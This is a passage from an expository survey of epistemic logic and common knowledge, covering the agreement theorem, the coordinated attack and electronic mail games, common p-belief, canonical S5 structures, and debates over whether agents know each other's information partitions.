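Agent 1 announces the same number twice, but only the second announcement is informative. After agent 2 has ruled out state 4, agent 1 would know if the state were 3, and would announce 0. By repeating $1/2$ he rules out state 3, which leaves agent 2 with the cell $\{1,2\}$ and a posterior of $1/2$.

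John Geanakoplos and Herakles Polemarchakis proved in 1982 that this process always ends in agreement when there are finitely many states. Only finitely many announcements can remove a state, and once the removals stop, each agent would announce the same number at every remaining state. Both posteriors are then common knowledge and, by Aumann's theorem, equal.

The exchange may be long and look unreasonable. In *Rational Dialogues*, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023) recall from their earlier paper that one agent can keep announcing $c$ and the other $d$ for any number of rounds before they suddenly agree on $c$. They prove that any finite sequence of probabilities strictly between 0 and 1 could be the start of an exchange between two rational agents with a common prior. In one example, the agents announce $1/4$ four times in a row and then both announce $3/4$. The only restriction is that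 if one agent announces 0 or 1, the other must agree at once.

The construction works backwards from the final opinion. To put an earlier announcement $b$ in front of an exchange that already works, it adds two states to each of the speaker's cells, one in $A$ and one outside it. The probabilities are chosen so that the speaker would announce $b$ in every cell, so the announcement reveals nothing. At the added states the other agent would know whether $A$ holds and would announce 1 or 0. Any other announcement from her rules those states out, and the original exchange continues. A transcript of opinions alone therefore cannot show that two people who keep disagreeing are irrational.

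Agents can agree without having learned everything they could from each other. A LessWrong review of the 1982 paper *We Can't Disagree Forever* gives an example in which Alice and Bob each roll a fair die in private. Whatever they roll, each gives probability $1/6$ to the numbers matching. This is common knowledge from the start, so announcing it reveals nothing. But they have distributed knowledge of whether the numbers match, and could find out by telling each other what they rolled. Such cases are rare because they depend on exact ties. If the six faces of the dice had slightly different probabilities, Alice's posterior would reveal her number.

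Conversely, equal posteriors may change once the agents announce them. In another example from the review, a coin is equally likely to be one that lands heads 90% of the time or one that lands tails 90% of the time. Someone tosses it twice, and Abigail and Benjamin each independently see one of the two tosses at random. If both see heads, each gives probability 90% to the coin favouring heads. When Abigail announces her probability, Benjamin learns that she saw heads. She may have seen the same toss, so his posterior rises only to about 94%.

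### Bets and agreed probabilities

The same process can undo a bet. Suppose agent 2 will pay agent 1 £3 if $A$ holds, and agent 1 will pay her £2 if it does not. At state 1, agent 1 expects to gain 50p and agent 2 expects to gain about 33p. If we ask them in turn whether they want the bet, agent 1 says yes, as he would at every state. Agent 2 says yes, which rules out state 4, where she would know she would lose. Agent 1 says yes again, which rules out state 3. Agent 2's posterior is now $1/2$, so she expects to lose 50p and refuses. Lehrer and Samet (2011), in *Agreeing to agree*, describe this process for bets in general and credit the result to Sebenius and Geanakoplos. The result applies only to bets that agents make because their information differs, and two people with different priors may both go on wanting to bet.

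Lehrer and Samet also ask when the agents can have common knowledge that they share a posterior strictly between 0 and 1. With finitely many states, some common prior makes this possible exactly when, at some state, it is common knowledge that neither agent knows whether $A$ holds. In the four-state example, the meet has a single cell and, at state 4, agent 2 knows that $A$ holds, so no common prior makes this possible. Agreement becomes possible only after the announcements change the partitions.

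### Coordinated attack

Common knowledge also matters when agents must act together. In the *coordinated attack problem*, which Halpern and Moses analysed in their 1984 paper, two generals on opposite hills will win if they attack together but lose badly if one attacks alone. They can communicate only by messengers, whom the enemy may capture. General 1 sends a message if conditions favour an attack. General 2 sends a confirmation, general 1 confirms the confirmation, and so on until a messenger fails to arrive.

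Let state 0 be the one where conditions are unfavourable and nobody sends anything. For $n\ge 1$, let state $n$ be the one where the generals send $n$ messages and the last goes missing. Each general knows only which messages have arrived, so the cells are

$$\text{General 1:}\quad \{0\},\ \{1,2\},\ \{3,4\},\dots\qquad\qquad \text{General 2:}\quad \{0,1\},\ \{2,3\},\ \{4,5\},\dots$$

At state 2, for example, general 1 does not know whether the enemy captured his own messenger or the one bringing the reply. Each cell of one general's partition overlaps the next cell of the other's. The partitions are the same as those of the tank with no upper limit, with the two agents exchanged. The fact that conditions are favourable is therefore mutual knowledge of order $k$ exactly when the generals have sent more than $k$ messages, and it is never common knowledge.

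Suppose neither general is willing to attack alone, and neither attacks at state 0. Let $F$ be the event that both attack. The generals know their own decisions, so whenever $F$ holds, each knows that both are attacking. This makes $F$ self-evident, and a self-evident event is a union of cells of the meet. The meet has only one cell because the ladder connects all the states. So the generals attack at every state or at none. They don't attack at state 0, so they never attack.

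A general might reasonably object that war always involves some risk, and that once a hundred messages have arrived, it is worth attacking despite a small chance of being alone.

### The electronic mail game

Rubinstein's *The Electronic Mail Game* (1989) replaced the absolute requirement with payoffs, so players may take risks when the odds are good. Two players each choose a safe or a risky action. Usually it is best for both to play safe, but with probability $r<1/2$ they are in a game where it is best for both to take the risk. The payoffs satisfy $L>M>0$.

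| Choices | Usual game | Special game |
|---|---|---|
| Both safe | $M$ each | 0 each |
| Both risky | 0 each | $M$ each |
| One safe, one risky | Safe player gets 0, risky player loses $L$ | Safe player gets 0, risky player loses $L$ |

Only player 1 learns which game it is. If it is the special game, her computer sends player 2 a message, his computer automatically confirms it, hers confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message is lost with small probability $\varepsilon$, which ends the exchange. The states and cells are the same as in the generals' problem. State 0 has probability $1-r$, and state $n\ge 1$ has probability $r\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{n-1}$.

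If it were common knowledge that the players were in the special game, both could take the risk, and neither would gain by switching to the safe action. An equilibrium is a pair of plans such that neither player can do better by changing only their own plan. Rubinstein proved that when the players communicate by these messages, there is only one equilibrium in which player 1 plays safe in the usual game, and in it both players always play safe. The proof goes through the cells of the players' partitions in order, one at a time.

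1. At state 0, player 1 knows that it is the usual game and plays safe.
2. Player 2's first cell is $\{0,1\}$. Since $r<1/2$, he gives state 0 a probability of more than one half. If he took the risk, he would lose $L$ there and could gain at most $M$ at state 1, so on average he would lose. The safe action never costs him anything, so he plays safe.
3. Player 1's next cell is $\{1,2\}$. Player 2 plays safe at state 1, and the probability she gives to state 1 is

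$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon+\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}=\frac{1}{2-\varepsilon}>\frac12.$$

4. The calculation in step 2 therefore applies to her as well, and she plays safe. The same is true of player 2 in the cell $\{2,3\}$, and so on up the ladder.

The probability in step 3 does not depend on how many messages have arrived. In every cell above the first, the lower state has probability $1/(2-\varepsilon)$. A player waiting for a confirmation always thinks it slightly more likely that their own message was lost than that the reply was, because the other computer replies only if the message arrives.

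Making the network more reliable does not help either. If $\varepsilon=0.01$, the computers send 100 messages on average in the special game, and more than 60% of the time it is mutual knowledge of order 50 that this game is being played, but the players still never take the risk. With $\varepsilon=0$, the exchange would never stop and they could coordinate.

Many people find it hard to believe that they would play safe after 50 confirmations. The proof needs one more step of reasoning for each message, so players who think only a few steps ahead never carry the argument as far as 50 messages, and may well take the risk. The game is therefore a better guide to what ideal reasoners would do than to how people behave.

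A different reply concerns the way the messages travel. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* replaces the chain of confirmations with a mediator who informs both players symmetrically. In a simple version, the mediator sends each player one message in the special game, and each message independently goes missing with probability $\varepsilon$. A player who receives a message then gives probability $1-\varepsilon$ to the other having received one too. If both plan to take the risk when they receive a message, doing so is worthwhile as long as

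$$(1-\varepsilon)M>\varepsilon L.$$

If $L=3M$, for example, this holds whenever $\varepsilon$ is below $1/4$. When both messages arrive, each player knows that they are playing the special game, but neither knows that the other knows. The players can therefore coordinate with only first-order mutual knowledge, whereas in Rubinstein's game no finite order of mutual knowledge is enough.

### Common p-belief

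Monderer and Samet's 1989 idea of *common $p$-belief* explains this difference. An agent $p$-believes an event if her posterior probability of it is at least $p$. An event is *$p$-self-evident* if everyone $p$-believes it whenever it holds, and $e$ is common $p$-belief at $s$ if some $p$-self-evident event contains $s$ and everyone $p$-believes $e$ throughout it. With the mediator, the event that both messages arrive is $(1-\varepsilon)$-self-evident, so when it happens the special game is common $(1-\varepsilon)$-belief. In Rubinstein's game, the special game is never common $p$-belief for any $p\ge 1/2$. A $p$-self-evident event that made it so would have to leave out state 0, so it would have a lowest state $m\geq 1$. At $m$, one player's cell is $\{m-1,m\}$, and that player gives $m$ a probability of less than one half, so she does not $p$-believe the event.

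Pacuit and Yang (2025), in *Common p-Belief with Plausibility Measures*, attribute a version of the agreement theorem for common $p$-belief to Monderer and Samet, with a later refinement by Neeman. If agents with a common prior have common $p$-belief of their posteriors, the posteriors differ by at most $1-p$. At state 1 of the four-state example, the event $\{1,2\}$ is $2/3$-self-evident, because agent 1 knows it and agent 2 gives it probability $2/3$. Throughout this event, both agents know that the posteriors are $1/2$ and $1/3$. The posteriors are therefore common $2/3$-belief, and they differ by $1/6$, within the bound of $1/3$. Pacuit and Yang look for the weakest assumptions about belief that give a result of this kind, and replace probabilities with more general measures of plausibility.

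*Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems* (Pawlowitsch, Schrott and Toneian, 2026) extends approximate agreement to models with uncountably many states. It replaces the self-evident event with one that each agent can recognise up to a relative error $\delta$, and that has all but a share $\varepsilon$ of its probability inside the event in question. If two agents' posteriors are common knowledge in this approximate sense, they differ by at most $2(\delta+\varepsilon)$, provided $\delta$ and $\varepsilon$ are small.

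Their results also cover agents who announce posteriors over a noisy channel. If the random errors have variance at most $\varepsilon$, the average squared difference between the agents' final posteriors for an event is at most $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. When the errors have a standard deviation of 0.01, for example, the bound allows a typical difference of 0.1, ten times as large. The bound shrinks to zero as the noise does.

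Other recent work extends this reasoning about levels of knowledge to larger groups. *Interim correlated rationalizability in large games* (2025) describes a coordinated attack by a continuum of players who receive a signal that may die out along the way. They have common certainty of the situation only if the signal never dies out. *Local Global Games and Network Common Learning* (2026) adapts common $p$-belief to players on a network. Its proof that coordination can be impossible resembles Rubinstein's, but uses distance along a bottleneck in the network instead of the number of messages.

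## Whether the agents must know each other's partitions

Ever since we introduced the tank, we have assumed that both agents know where the lines are on both gauges. The six states do not record this. They record only how much the tank holds. Moscati (2007), in *Interactive and common knowledge of information partitions*, sets out the resulting worry, which looks like this in the tank example:

1. When the tank holds 4 litres, $K_1K_2(e)$ holds, where $e$ is the event that the tank is not full.
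2. We used agent 2's partition to calculate $K_2(e)$.
3. Someone in agent 1's position could reach the same conclusion only if he knew where the lines on agent 2's gauge are. Otherwise he would know that the tank holds 3 or 4 litres without knowing what follows about her.
4. Nothing in the model records whether he knows this.

It seems we can read $K_1K_2(e)$ as "agent 1 knows that agent 2 knows $e$" only if agent 1 knows agent 2's partition. For a similar reading of $K_2K_1K_2(e)$, agent 2 apparently has to know that agent 1 knows her partition. Common knowledge includes every level, so it seems to require that the partitions themselves are common knowledge. If so, the agreement theorem has an extra premise that does not appear in its proof.

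### Splitting the states

Aumann replied in 1976 that assuming the partitions are common knowledge involves no loss of generality. A full description of a state includes how each person gets information there, so it already determines which states each person cannot distinguish from it. In 1987 he wrote that common knowledge of the partitions "is not an assumption, but a 'theorem', a tautology". He argued that if agent 1 did not know at some state which of two partitions agent 2 has, that state would not be fully described, and the modeller should split it into two.

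We can do this to the tank. Suppose agent 1 does not know whether agent 2's gauge has a line between 5 and 6 litres. We write each state as a level and a letter, $a$ if the line is there and $b$ if it is not. Agent 2 can see her own gauge. The twelve states then have the cells

$$\text{Agent 1:}\quad \{1a,1b,2a,2b\},\ \{3a,3b,4a,4b\},\ \{5a,5b,6a,6b\}$$

$$\text{Agent 2:}\quad \{1a\},\ \{2a,3a\},\ \{4a,5a\},\ \{6a\},\ \{1b\},\ \{2b,3b\},\ \{4b,5b,6b\}.$$

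At $1a$ to $5a$ and $1b$ to $3b$, agent 2 now knows that the tank is not full. At $4a$, agent 1 considers $4b$ possible, so he does not know that she knows this. In the six-state model, he did know that she knew when the tank held 4 litres. The six-state model is therefore wrong for an agent who has not seen the other gauge, but a larger partition model describes him correctly by representing his uncertainty about her partition as uncertainty about the state.

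The larger model has partitions too, so the same worry applies to it. It is common knowledge in the twelve-state model that agent 1 cannot tell $a$ from $b$. If agent 2 is unsure whether he has seen her gauge, we have to split the states again, and further doubts may require further splits. Moscati objects that the number of splits has no limit, even with two agents and a single yes-or-no fact. Aumann raised the difficulty himself in notes from 1989, where he asked whether we would need one model on top of another without end.

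### Moscati's answer

Moscati thinks that the definition of $K$ is enough to answer the worry, without any splitting. In the six-state model, the event that agent 2 knows that the tank holds at most 4 litres is $\{1,2,3\}$, which is also the event that the tank holds at most 3 litres. When the tank holds 1 litre, agent 1's cell is $\{1,2\}$, so he knows that it holds at most 3. Since the two events are the same, he also knows that agent 2 knows that it holds at most 4. This argument uses no premise about what he knows of her gauge.

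The argument relies on two properties that Moscati calls Substitutivity and Immediacy. Substitutivity means that an agent who knows an event knows it under every description. Immediacy means that she knows every event that contains her cell, whether or not she has thought about it. Ordinary knowledge has neither property. Someone may know that the morning star is Venus without knowing that the evening star is. Moscati accepts this and concludes that the puzzle comes from reading $K$ as ordinary knowledge.

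He is right that the calculation needs no further premise, and it remains valid even if someone has never seen the other gauge. But we usually want to know whether a model describes the people in it, and the six-state model gives the wrong answer about that person, so it is the wrong model to use.

### The S5 axioms

Aumann's later reply, in the 1999 paper that grew out of his notes, was to construct all the possible states explicitly. Like Samet in 1990, he treated a state as a list of true sentences. To decide which lists are possible, we need rules of reasoning about knowledge. The usual ones are those of S5. For all sentences $\varphi$ and $\psi$ and every agent $i$, the axioms are:

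- every sentence that is true by virtue of "and", "or" and "not" alone, such as $K_1p\vee\neg K_1p$
- *distribution*: $K_i(\varphi\Rightarrow\psi)\Rightarrow(K_i\varphi\Rightarrow K_i\psi)$
- *truth*: $K_i\varphi\Rightarrow\varphi$
- *positive introspection*: $K_i\varphi\Rightarrow K_iK_i\varphi$
- *negative introspection*: $\neg K_i\varphi\Rightarrow K_i\neg K_i\varphi$

There are also two inference rules. *Modus ponens* lets us infer $\psi$ from $\varphi$ and $\varphi\Rightarrow\psi$. *Necessitation* lets us infer $K_i\varphi$ from $\varphi$ when $\varphi$ is a theorem, meaning a sentence we can prove from the axioms alone.

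Necessitation does not generally apply to assumptions. If we assume $K_1p$, we can derive $p$ but not $K_2p$, since agent 2 may know nothing about $p$. Artemov proves that we may use necessitation on a set of assumptions exactly when common knowledge of those assumptions follows from them. The theorems of S5 meet this condition, because we can apply necessitation to them as often as we like, with any agents in any order. S5 therefore makes it common knowledge that everyone's knowledge obeys the axioms, but this is much less than common knowledge of anyone's partition.

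### States as lists of sentences

A list of sentences is *consistent* if no contradiction follows from it, and *complete* if, for every sentence, it contains either that sentence or its negation. The states of the *canonical structure* are the complete and consistent lists. A basic sentence is true at a state if it is on the list. Agent $i$ cannot tell two states apart exactly when both lists contain the same sentences of the form $K_i\varphi$. These sentences act as the agent's signal, and having the same signal is an equivalence relation.

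With one agent and one basic sentence $p$, there are exactly four states. Artemov (2016), in *Knowing the Model*, works them out:

| State | Sentences that determine the list |
|---|---|
| $w_1$ | $Kp$ |
| $w_2$ | $p$ and $\neg Kp$ |
| $w_3$ | $\neg p$ and $\neg K\neg p$ |
| $w_4$ | $K\neg p$ |

The agent knows the same sentences at $w_2$ and $w_3$, so the cells are $\{w_1\}$, $\{w_2,w_3\}$ and $\{w_4\}$.

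We can now decide whether an agent knows $\varphi$ at a state either by looking for $K_i\varphi$ on the list or by checking whether $\varphi$ holds throughout the agent's cell, and the two methods always agree.

**Truth lemma.** In the canonical structure, a sentence is true at a state if and only if it is on that state's list.

The proof is by induction on the structure of the sentence. The cases for basic sentences, "not" and "and" are straightforward. The remaining case is to show that $K_i\varphi$ is on the list $s$ exactly when $\varphi$ is on every list that agent $i$ cannot distinguish from $s$.

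If $K_i\varphi$ is on $s$, then it is also on every state $t$ that $i$ cannot tell from $s$, so by the truth axiom $\varphi$ is on every such $t$.

*If $K_i\varphi$ is not on $s$.* We need a state $t$ that $i$ cannot tell from $s$ and where $\varphi$ is false. Collect all the sentences of the form $K_i\psi$ or $\neg K_i\psi$ on $s$, and add $\neg\varphi$. Suppose this collection were inconsistent. A proof uses only finitely many sentences, so there would be some $\chi_1,\dots,\chi_m$ in the collection, each beginning with $K_i$ or $\neg K_i$, for which

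$$\chi_1\wedge\dots\wedge\chi_m\Rightarrow\varphi$$

is a theorem. By necessitation and distribution, so is

$$K_i\chi_1\wedge\dots\wedge K_i\chi_m\Rightarrow K_i\varphi.$$

By the introspection axioms, each $K_i\chi_j$ is on $s$, so $K_i\varphi$ would be on $s$ too, but it is not. The collection is therefore consistent. We extend it to a complete list $t$ by going through all the sentences of the language in some order, adding each one if the result stays consistent and its negation if not. The list $t$ contains $\neg\varphi$. It has exactly the same sentences of the form $K_i\psi$ as $s$, since for each $\psi$ the collection already contained either $K_i\psi$ or its negation.

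The lemma implies that S5 is *complete*, meaning that every sentence true at every state of every partition model is a theorem. If $\varphi$ is not a theorem, then $\neg\varphi$ is consistent, and we can extend it to a complete list in the same way. This list is a state of the canonical structure, and $\varphi$ is false there. Conversely, every theorem is true in every partition model, because the axioms express the properties of $K$ that we proved from cells. Other axioms match other kinds of relation. If we drop negative introspection, for example, the theorems are the sentences valid in all models whose relations are reflexive and transitive. *Set-Theoretic Completeness for Epistemic and Conditional Logic* reviews several such results.

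### What the construction shows about knowing the partitions

If the tank's only basic sentence is "the tank is not full", both tank models appear inside the canonical structure. State 4 of the six-state model becomes a list containing $K_1K_2p$, and state $4a$ of the twelve-state model becomes one containing $\neg K_1K_2p$. The canonical structure therefore contains states in which agent 1 knows what follows from agent 2's readings and states in which he does not, and the facts determine which kind he is in. It doesn't assume that he understands her gauge.

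Aumann drew the stronger conclusion that all the agents "know" all the partitions. In the canonical structure, the operators $K_i$ determine the partitions, so agents who "know" the operators also "know" the partitions. He thought that to "know" $K_1$, agent 2 needed only to understand that it turns "it will snow" into "agent 1 knows that it will snow". Otherwise, she could not even consider sentences about his knowledge.

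Aumann put "know" in quotation marks because this kind of knowing has no symbol in the language, and Moscati criticises him for leaving it undefined. Moscati also objects that knowing what it means for someone to expect snow is of little use in a game, where we need to know whether they do expect it. This second objection does not seem to apply to Aumann, who distinguished the two and stated that understanding $K_1$ does not give agent 2 any particular fact about what agent 1 knows.

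Artemov's 2016 paper raises a different problem. The truth lemma holds because the canonical structure contains *every* consistent list. If we keep only $w_1$ and $w_2$, the two states where $p$ is true, the agent's cell at $w_2$ becomes $\{w_2\}$. She then knows $p$ according to her partition, but the list at $w_2$ still contains $\neg Kp$.

When someone publicly announced $p$, we deleted the same kind of states and then recalculated what everyone knew from the smaller cells, which was right because the agents had heard the announcement. If nobody has told the agent that $w_3$ and $w_4$ are impossible, the old list describes her better than the smaller cell does. Artemov therefore argues that when we calculate knowledge from cells, we assume that the agents know which states are in the model. He calls this a hidden assumption of epistemic logic. The two methods can disagree only if the deletion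 removes some but not all of the states in someone's cell, as it does here with $\{w_2,w_3\}$.

### Building the states level by level

We can also describe a state without using sentences, by starting with the facts and adding the agents' information one level at a time. Fagin, Halpern and Vardi (1991), in *A model-theoretic analysis of knowledge*, call the result a *knowledge structure*. Level 0 specifies which basic sentences are true. Level 1 adds, for each agent, the set of level-0 descriptions that the agent considers possible. Level 2 adds the set of level-1 descriptions that each agent considers possible, and so on. Three conditions keep the levels in order:

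- The true description is always among those that an agent considers possible.
- In every description that an agent considers possible, the agent's own information at the lower levels is what it actually is.
- If we remove the top level from the descriptions that an agent considers possible, we get the ones that the agent considered possible a level below.

With one agent and one basic sentence, there are two descriptions at level 0 and four at level 1, $w_1$ to $w_4$. There are still four at every later level because the agent's information about her own information is fixed.

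With two agents the number keeps growing. There are eight descriptions at level 1, since $p$ is true or false and each agent either knows which or does not. At level 2, suppose first that agent 1 knows whether $p$ is true. Then either he also knows whether agent 2 knows, or he does not, which makes 2 options. Now suppose that he doesn't know whether $p$ is true. For the actual truth value, he must consider agent 2's actual position possible, and he may or may not consider the other one possible. For the opposite truth value, he can consider either position possible, or both. This makes $2\times3=6$ options. The same count applies to agent 2, so the total is

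$$2\times(2+6)\times(2+6)=128.$$

The sequence of descriptions through all the finite levels carries the same information as a complete list of sentences. According to Simon (2018), in *The Common Knowledge of Formula Exclusion*, the resulting structure is the canonical one. Levels have the advantage of continuing past the finite ones, which sentences of finite length cannot do.

### How many states there are

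With one agent and $m$ basic sentences, there are $2^m$ ways for the basic sentences to be true or false. A state consists of the actual one together with any set of the others that the agent also considers possible, so the number of states is

$$2^m\times 2^{2^m-1}.$$

This gives 4 states for one basic sentence, 32 for two and 1,024 for three.

With two agents, there are uncountably many states even for one basic sentence $p$. Heifetz, in *How canonical is the canonical model?*, describes a model that shows this. A state consists of the truth value of $p$ and, for each agent, an infinite sequence of 0s and 1s with infinitely many 0s. Every agent knows their own sequence. An agent whose first digit is 1 also knows whether $p$ is true. Each later 1 tells the agent the other's preceding digit, so an agent whose second digit is 1 knows the other's first digit. If a digit is 0, the agent lacks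 the corresponding information.

Each digit then represents whether an agent knows something. Agent 1's first digit is 1 exactly when he knows whether $p$ is true. His second is 1 exactly when he knows whether agent 2 knows whether $p$ is true, and his third when he knows whether she knows whether *he* knows. The language has a sentence for each of these conditions, so two states with different digits differ in which sentences are true. There are as many such sequences as there are real numbers (the *continuum*), so there are at least that many states. There cannot be more if there are finitely many basic sentences, because the language then has only countably many sentences and a state is a set of them.

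### Do the sentences determine the partitions?

Aumann's construction does not fully answer the worry, because the sentences at each state can leave more than one possible partition for an agent. Fagin, Halpern and Vardi found an example by adding a third person to the kind of model that Rubinstein used for his e-mail game. In a version with the two generals, the states $0,1,2,\dots$ record how many messages they have sent, and conditions are favourable at every state except 0. Now add a state $\infty$, at which the generals have met face to face and established that conditions are favourable. Both can recognise this state, so the favourable conditions are common knowledge there, but not at any numbered state.

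A spy has no information about the messages. In the first version of the model, he does not know whether the generals have met, so his single cell contains $\infty$ and all the numbered states. In the second, he knows that they have not met, so we delete $\infty$ and his cell contains only the numbered states. The spy therefore knows in the second version, but not in the first, that the favourable conditions are not common knowledge between the generals.

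The two versions agree at every numbered state on every sentence built with the three knowledge operators. In the first version, a sentence with at most $d$ nested operators has the same truth value at $\infty$ as at every state above $d$. This holds for $d=0$ because conditions are favourable at all these states. Each added operator for a general moves us at most one state along the ladder. A sentence that begins with the spy's operator has the same truth value everywhere, because his cell contains every state. Therefore, if a sentence is false at $\infty$, it is also false at some numbered state, and the spy fails to know it whether or not his cell contains $\infty$.

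Adding an operator for common knowledge between the generals lets us express the difference, but richer languages do not remove the problem. Heifetz shows that it already arises with two agents in the canonical structure. In the model with infinite sequences, infinitely many of agent 2's digits are hidden from agent 1 in any of his cells. We can split one of these cells by telling him whether the hidden digits are all the same from some point on.

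A sentence of depth $n$ depends only on $p$ and the first $n$ digits of each sequence. Whatever the first $n$ digits are, the later ones may or may not settle down. So if agent 1 thought a sentence might be false before the split, each half of the cell contains a state where it is false, and he still thinks it might be. His partition is finer, but every sentence keeps its truth value. We can make or omit such a split in each of continuum many cells, so as many pairs of partitions fit the sentences as there are sets of real numbers. Aumann's partitions are the coarsest of these. Heifetz accepts Aumann's account of what it means to understand the operators but concludes that common knowledge of the *partitions* is still an "informal but meaningful meta-assumption".

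According to Heifetz, he and Samet proved that every partition model without duplicate states fits into a hierarchy that continues beyond the finite levels, and that the levels of this longer hierarchy do determine the model's partitions. But no single length is enough for all models. This bears out Aumann's fear that one would need an endless series of models.

The problem does not arise in the same form with probabilities. Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir constructed a universal space for agents with probabilistic beliefs in 1985, in which the finite levels determine the rest. The spy example shows why. At $\infty$ and at every state above $k$, the generals have mutual knowledge of order $k$ that conditions are favourable. As $k$ grows, the spy's probability for this event approaches his probability for $\infty$. His beliefs about the finite levels therefore determine how likely he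 thinks it is that the generals have met. Fagin, Geanakoplos and colleagues (1999), in *The hierarchical approach to modeling knowledge and common knowledge*, examine when the finite levels are enough, and find that with sets of possible states the answer can depend on how rich the states are.

### When the partitions are determined

The spy and the agents with infinite sequences all have infinite cells. Simon reports a 1994 result of Fagin's that the finite levels of a canonical state have only one possible continuation to higher levels exactly when every agent's cell is finite at all the states reachable from it. In that case, a model in which no two states agree on every sentence is an exact copy of part of the canonical structure. The six-state tank meets both conditions, because its cells have at most two states and each state is a different number of steps from the full tank, which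 sentences can express. The sentences therefore fix both partitions, including which of the six levels the lines on each gauge separate.

Simon also found that infinite cells do not always allow a second model like the one without $\infty$. The canonical structure has a part with infinite cells from which no state can be left out, although the continuation to higher levels is still not unique.

Specifying only what is common knowledge may not determine the agents' partitions. In *Locally finite knowledge structures* (2018), Simon considers finite lists of commonly known sentences. Such a list either determines a single finite model, up to duplicate states, or fits uncountably many different parts of the canonical structure, each with only finite cells. If $p$ is the only basic sentence, "it is common knowledge that $p$" is of the first kind, since it is a complete description. If only the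 theorems of S5 are common knowledge, the list is of the second kind, and the modeller also has to choose the partitions.

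## Objections to treating indistinguishability as an equivalence relation

So far we have counted two states as indistinguishable when the agent has the same information in both, which gives each agent a partition. *A Model for Knowledge*, the second chapter of the textbook by Fagin and colleagues, starts instead with a relation that links $s$ to $t$ if the agent, given his information at $s$, considers $t$ possible. This definition does not require the relation to be symmetric or transitive.

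For any relation, let $I(s)$ be the set of states that the agent considers possible at $s$, and define $K(e)=\{s : I(s)\subseteq e\}$ as before. The sets $I(s)$ may now overlap without being equal, and $s$ need not belong to $I(s)$.

### Properties of the relation and principles of knowledge

Each property we might require of the relation corresponds to one principle of knowledge. A relation is *Euclidean* if, whenever it links $s$ to both $t$ and $u$, it also links $t$ to $u$. It is *serial* if it links every state to at least one state.

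| Relation | In terms of $I$ | Principle |
|---|---|---|
| Reflexive | $s\in I(s)$ | Truth: $K(e)\subseteq e$ |
| Transitive | If $t\in I(s)$, then $I(t)\subseteq I(s)$ | Positive introspection: $K(e)\subseteq K(K(e))$ |
| Euclidean | If $t\in I(s)$, then $I(s)\subseteq I(t)$ | Negative introspection: $\neg K(e)\subseteq K(\neg K(e))$ |
| Serial | $I(s)\neq\varnothing$ | Consistency: $K(\varnothing)=\varnothing$ |
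| Symmetric | If $t\in I(s)$, then $s\in I(t)$ | $e\subseteq K(\neg K(\neg e))$ |

The last principle means that if something is true, the agent knows that she does not know its opposite.

In each row, the relation has the property exactly when the principle holds for every event. To derive the property from truth or positive introspection, we apply the principle to the event $I(s)$, which the agent always knows at $s$. By truth, $s$ is in $I(s)$. By positive introspection, she knows $I(s)$ at every state $t$ in $I(s)$, so $I(t)\subseteq I(s)$. For negative introspection, suppose that $t$ and $u$ are both in $I(s)$. At $s$ she does not know that the state differs from $u$, so by negative introspection she knows that she does not know it. She therefore does not know it at $t$ either, so $u$ is in $I(t)$.

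In the other direction, suppose the relation is Euclidean and she does not know $e$ at $s$. Then some $u$ in $I(s)$ is outside $e$. Since $u$ is also in $I(t)$ for every $t$ in $I(s)$, she does not know $e$ at any state she considers possible at $s$. The remaining cases are similar.

A reflexive and Euclidean relation is also symmetric and transitive, which matches our earlier derivation of positive introspection from truth and negative introspection. A critic who accepts that whatever is known is true therefore cannot reject positive introspection without also rejecting negative introspection. They can, however, reject negative introspection and keep positive introspection, as in Hintikka's S4.

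### Why the match needs frames

*Completeness and Complexity* gives a structure in which all the S5 axioms are true although the relation is not an equivalence relation. The structure has two states, $s$ and $t$, and one basic sentence $p$, which is true at both. The agent considers only $t$ possible at either state, so $I(s)=I(t)=\{t\}$. The relation is not reflexive, because at $s$ the agent does not consider $s$ possible.

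The two states nevertheless agree on every sentence, for the same reason as the two states of the coin under the cup. $K\varphi$ is true at each state exactly when $\varphi$ is true at $t$, so it always has the same truth value as $\varphi$. If we delete every $K$ from the S5 axioms, we get sentences such as $\varphi\Rightarrow\varphi$, which cannot be false.

The truth principle fails here for the event $\{t\}$, since $K(\{t\})=\{s,t\}$. No sentence is true only at $t$, so this failure does not violate the axioms. If we change the valuation so that $p$ is true only at $t$, the agent "knows" $p$ at $s$, where $p$ is false.

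A frame is a Kripke structure without its valuation, and a sentence is valid in a frame if it is true at every state under every valuation. Any event can be the meaning of $p$ under some valuation, including the events $I(s)$ that the proofs above needed. The S5 axioms are therefore valid in a frame exactly when its relations are equivalence relations. The result for a single structure is weaker: if all the S5 axioms are true throughout it, we can replace its relations with equivalence relations on the same states without changing the truth value of any sentence. In the two-state example it is enough to link each state only to itself.

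### Fred and his son

The two-state frame also fits an example from *Completeness and Complexity*, in which Fred refuses to consider it possible that his son Harry takes illegal drugs, even if Harry does. Let $s$ be the state in which Harry takes drugs and $t$ the state in which he does not. Fred considers only $t$ possible at both states, so at $s$ he claims to know something false.

One response is that Fred only believes that Harry is drug-free. His relation is still serial, transitive and Euclidean, which gives the logic KD45. This logic keeps positive and negative introspection but replaces the truth axiom with a consistency axiom, and researchers often use it to model belief.

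Suppose Fred is sure he knows that Harry is drug-free, but Harry takes drugs. If we use "know" strictly, so that only truths can be known, Fred does not know that Harry is drug-free. He also does not know that he doesn't know it, because he is sure that he does. The truth principle holds here, but negative introspection fails. It fails in the same way for anyone who mistakes a false belief for knowledge, which is one reason why many philosophers reject it.

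### The dog that did not bark

Negative introspection can also fail for someone with no false beliefs. In a Sherlock Holmes story, Holmes draws a conclusion from the fact that a dog did nothing in the night. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Common Knowledge* turns this into a model with two states. At $a$ there was an intruder and the dog barked, and at $b$ there was no intruder and the dog was silent. Holmes can tell the states apart. Watson would have noticed barking, but he does not notice silence, so he is like the listener who concludes nothing from a silent smoke alarm. His sets are

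$$I(a)=\{a\},\qquad I(b)=\{a,b\}.$$

Now we can calculate what Watson knows about the event $\{a\}$ that there was an intruder:

$$K(\{a\})=\{a\},\qquad \neg K(\{a\})=\{b\},\qquad K(\neg K(\{a\}))=K(\{b\})=\varnothing.$$

At $b$, Watson does not know that there was an intruder, and he does not know that he does not know it. His relation is reflexive, so what he knows is true, and transitive, so he knows that he knows it. It is not symmetric, because he considers $a$ possible at $b$ but does not consider $b$ possible at $a$.

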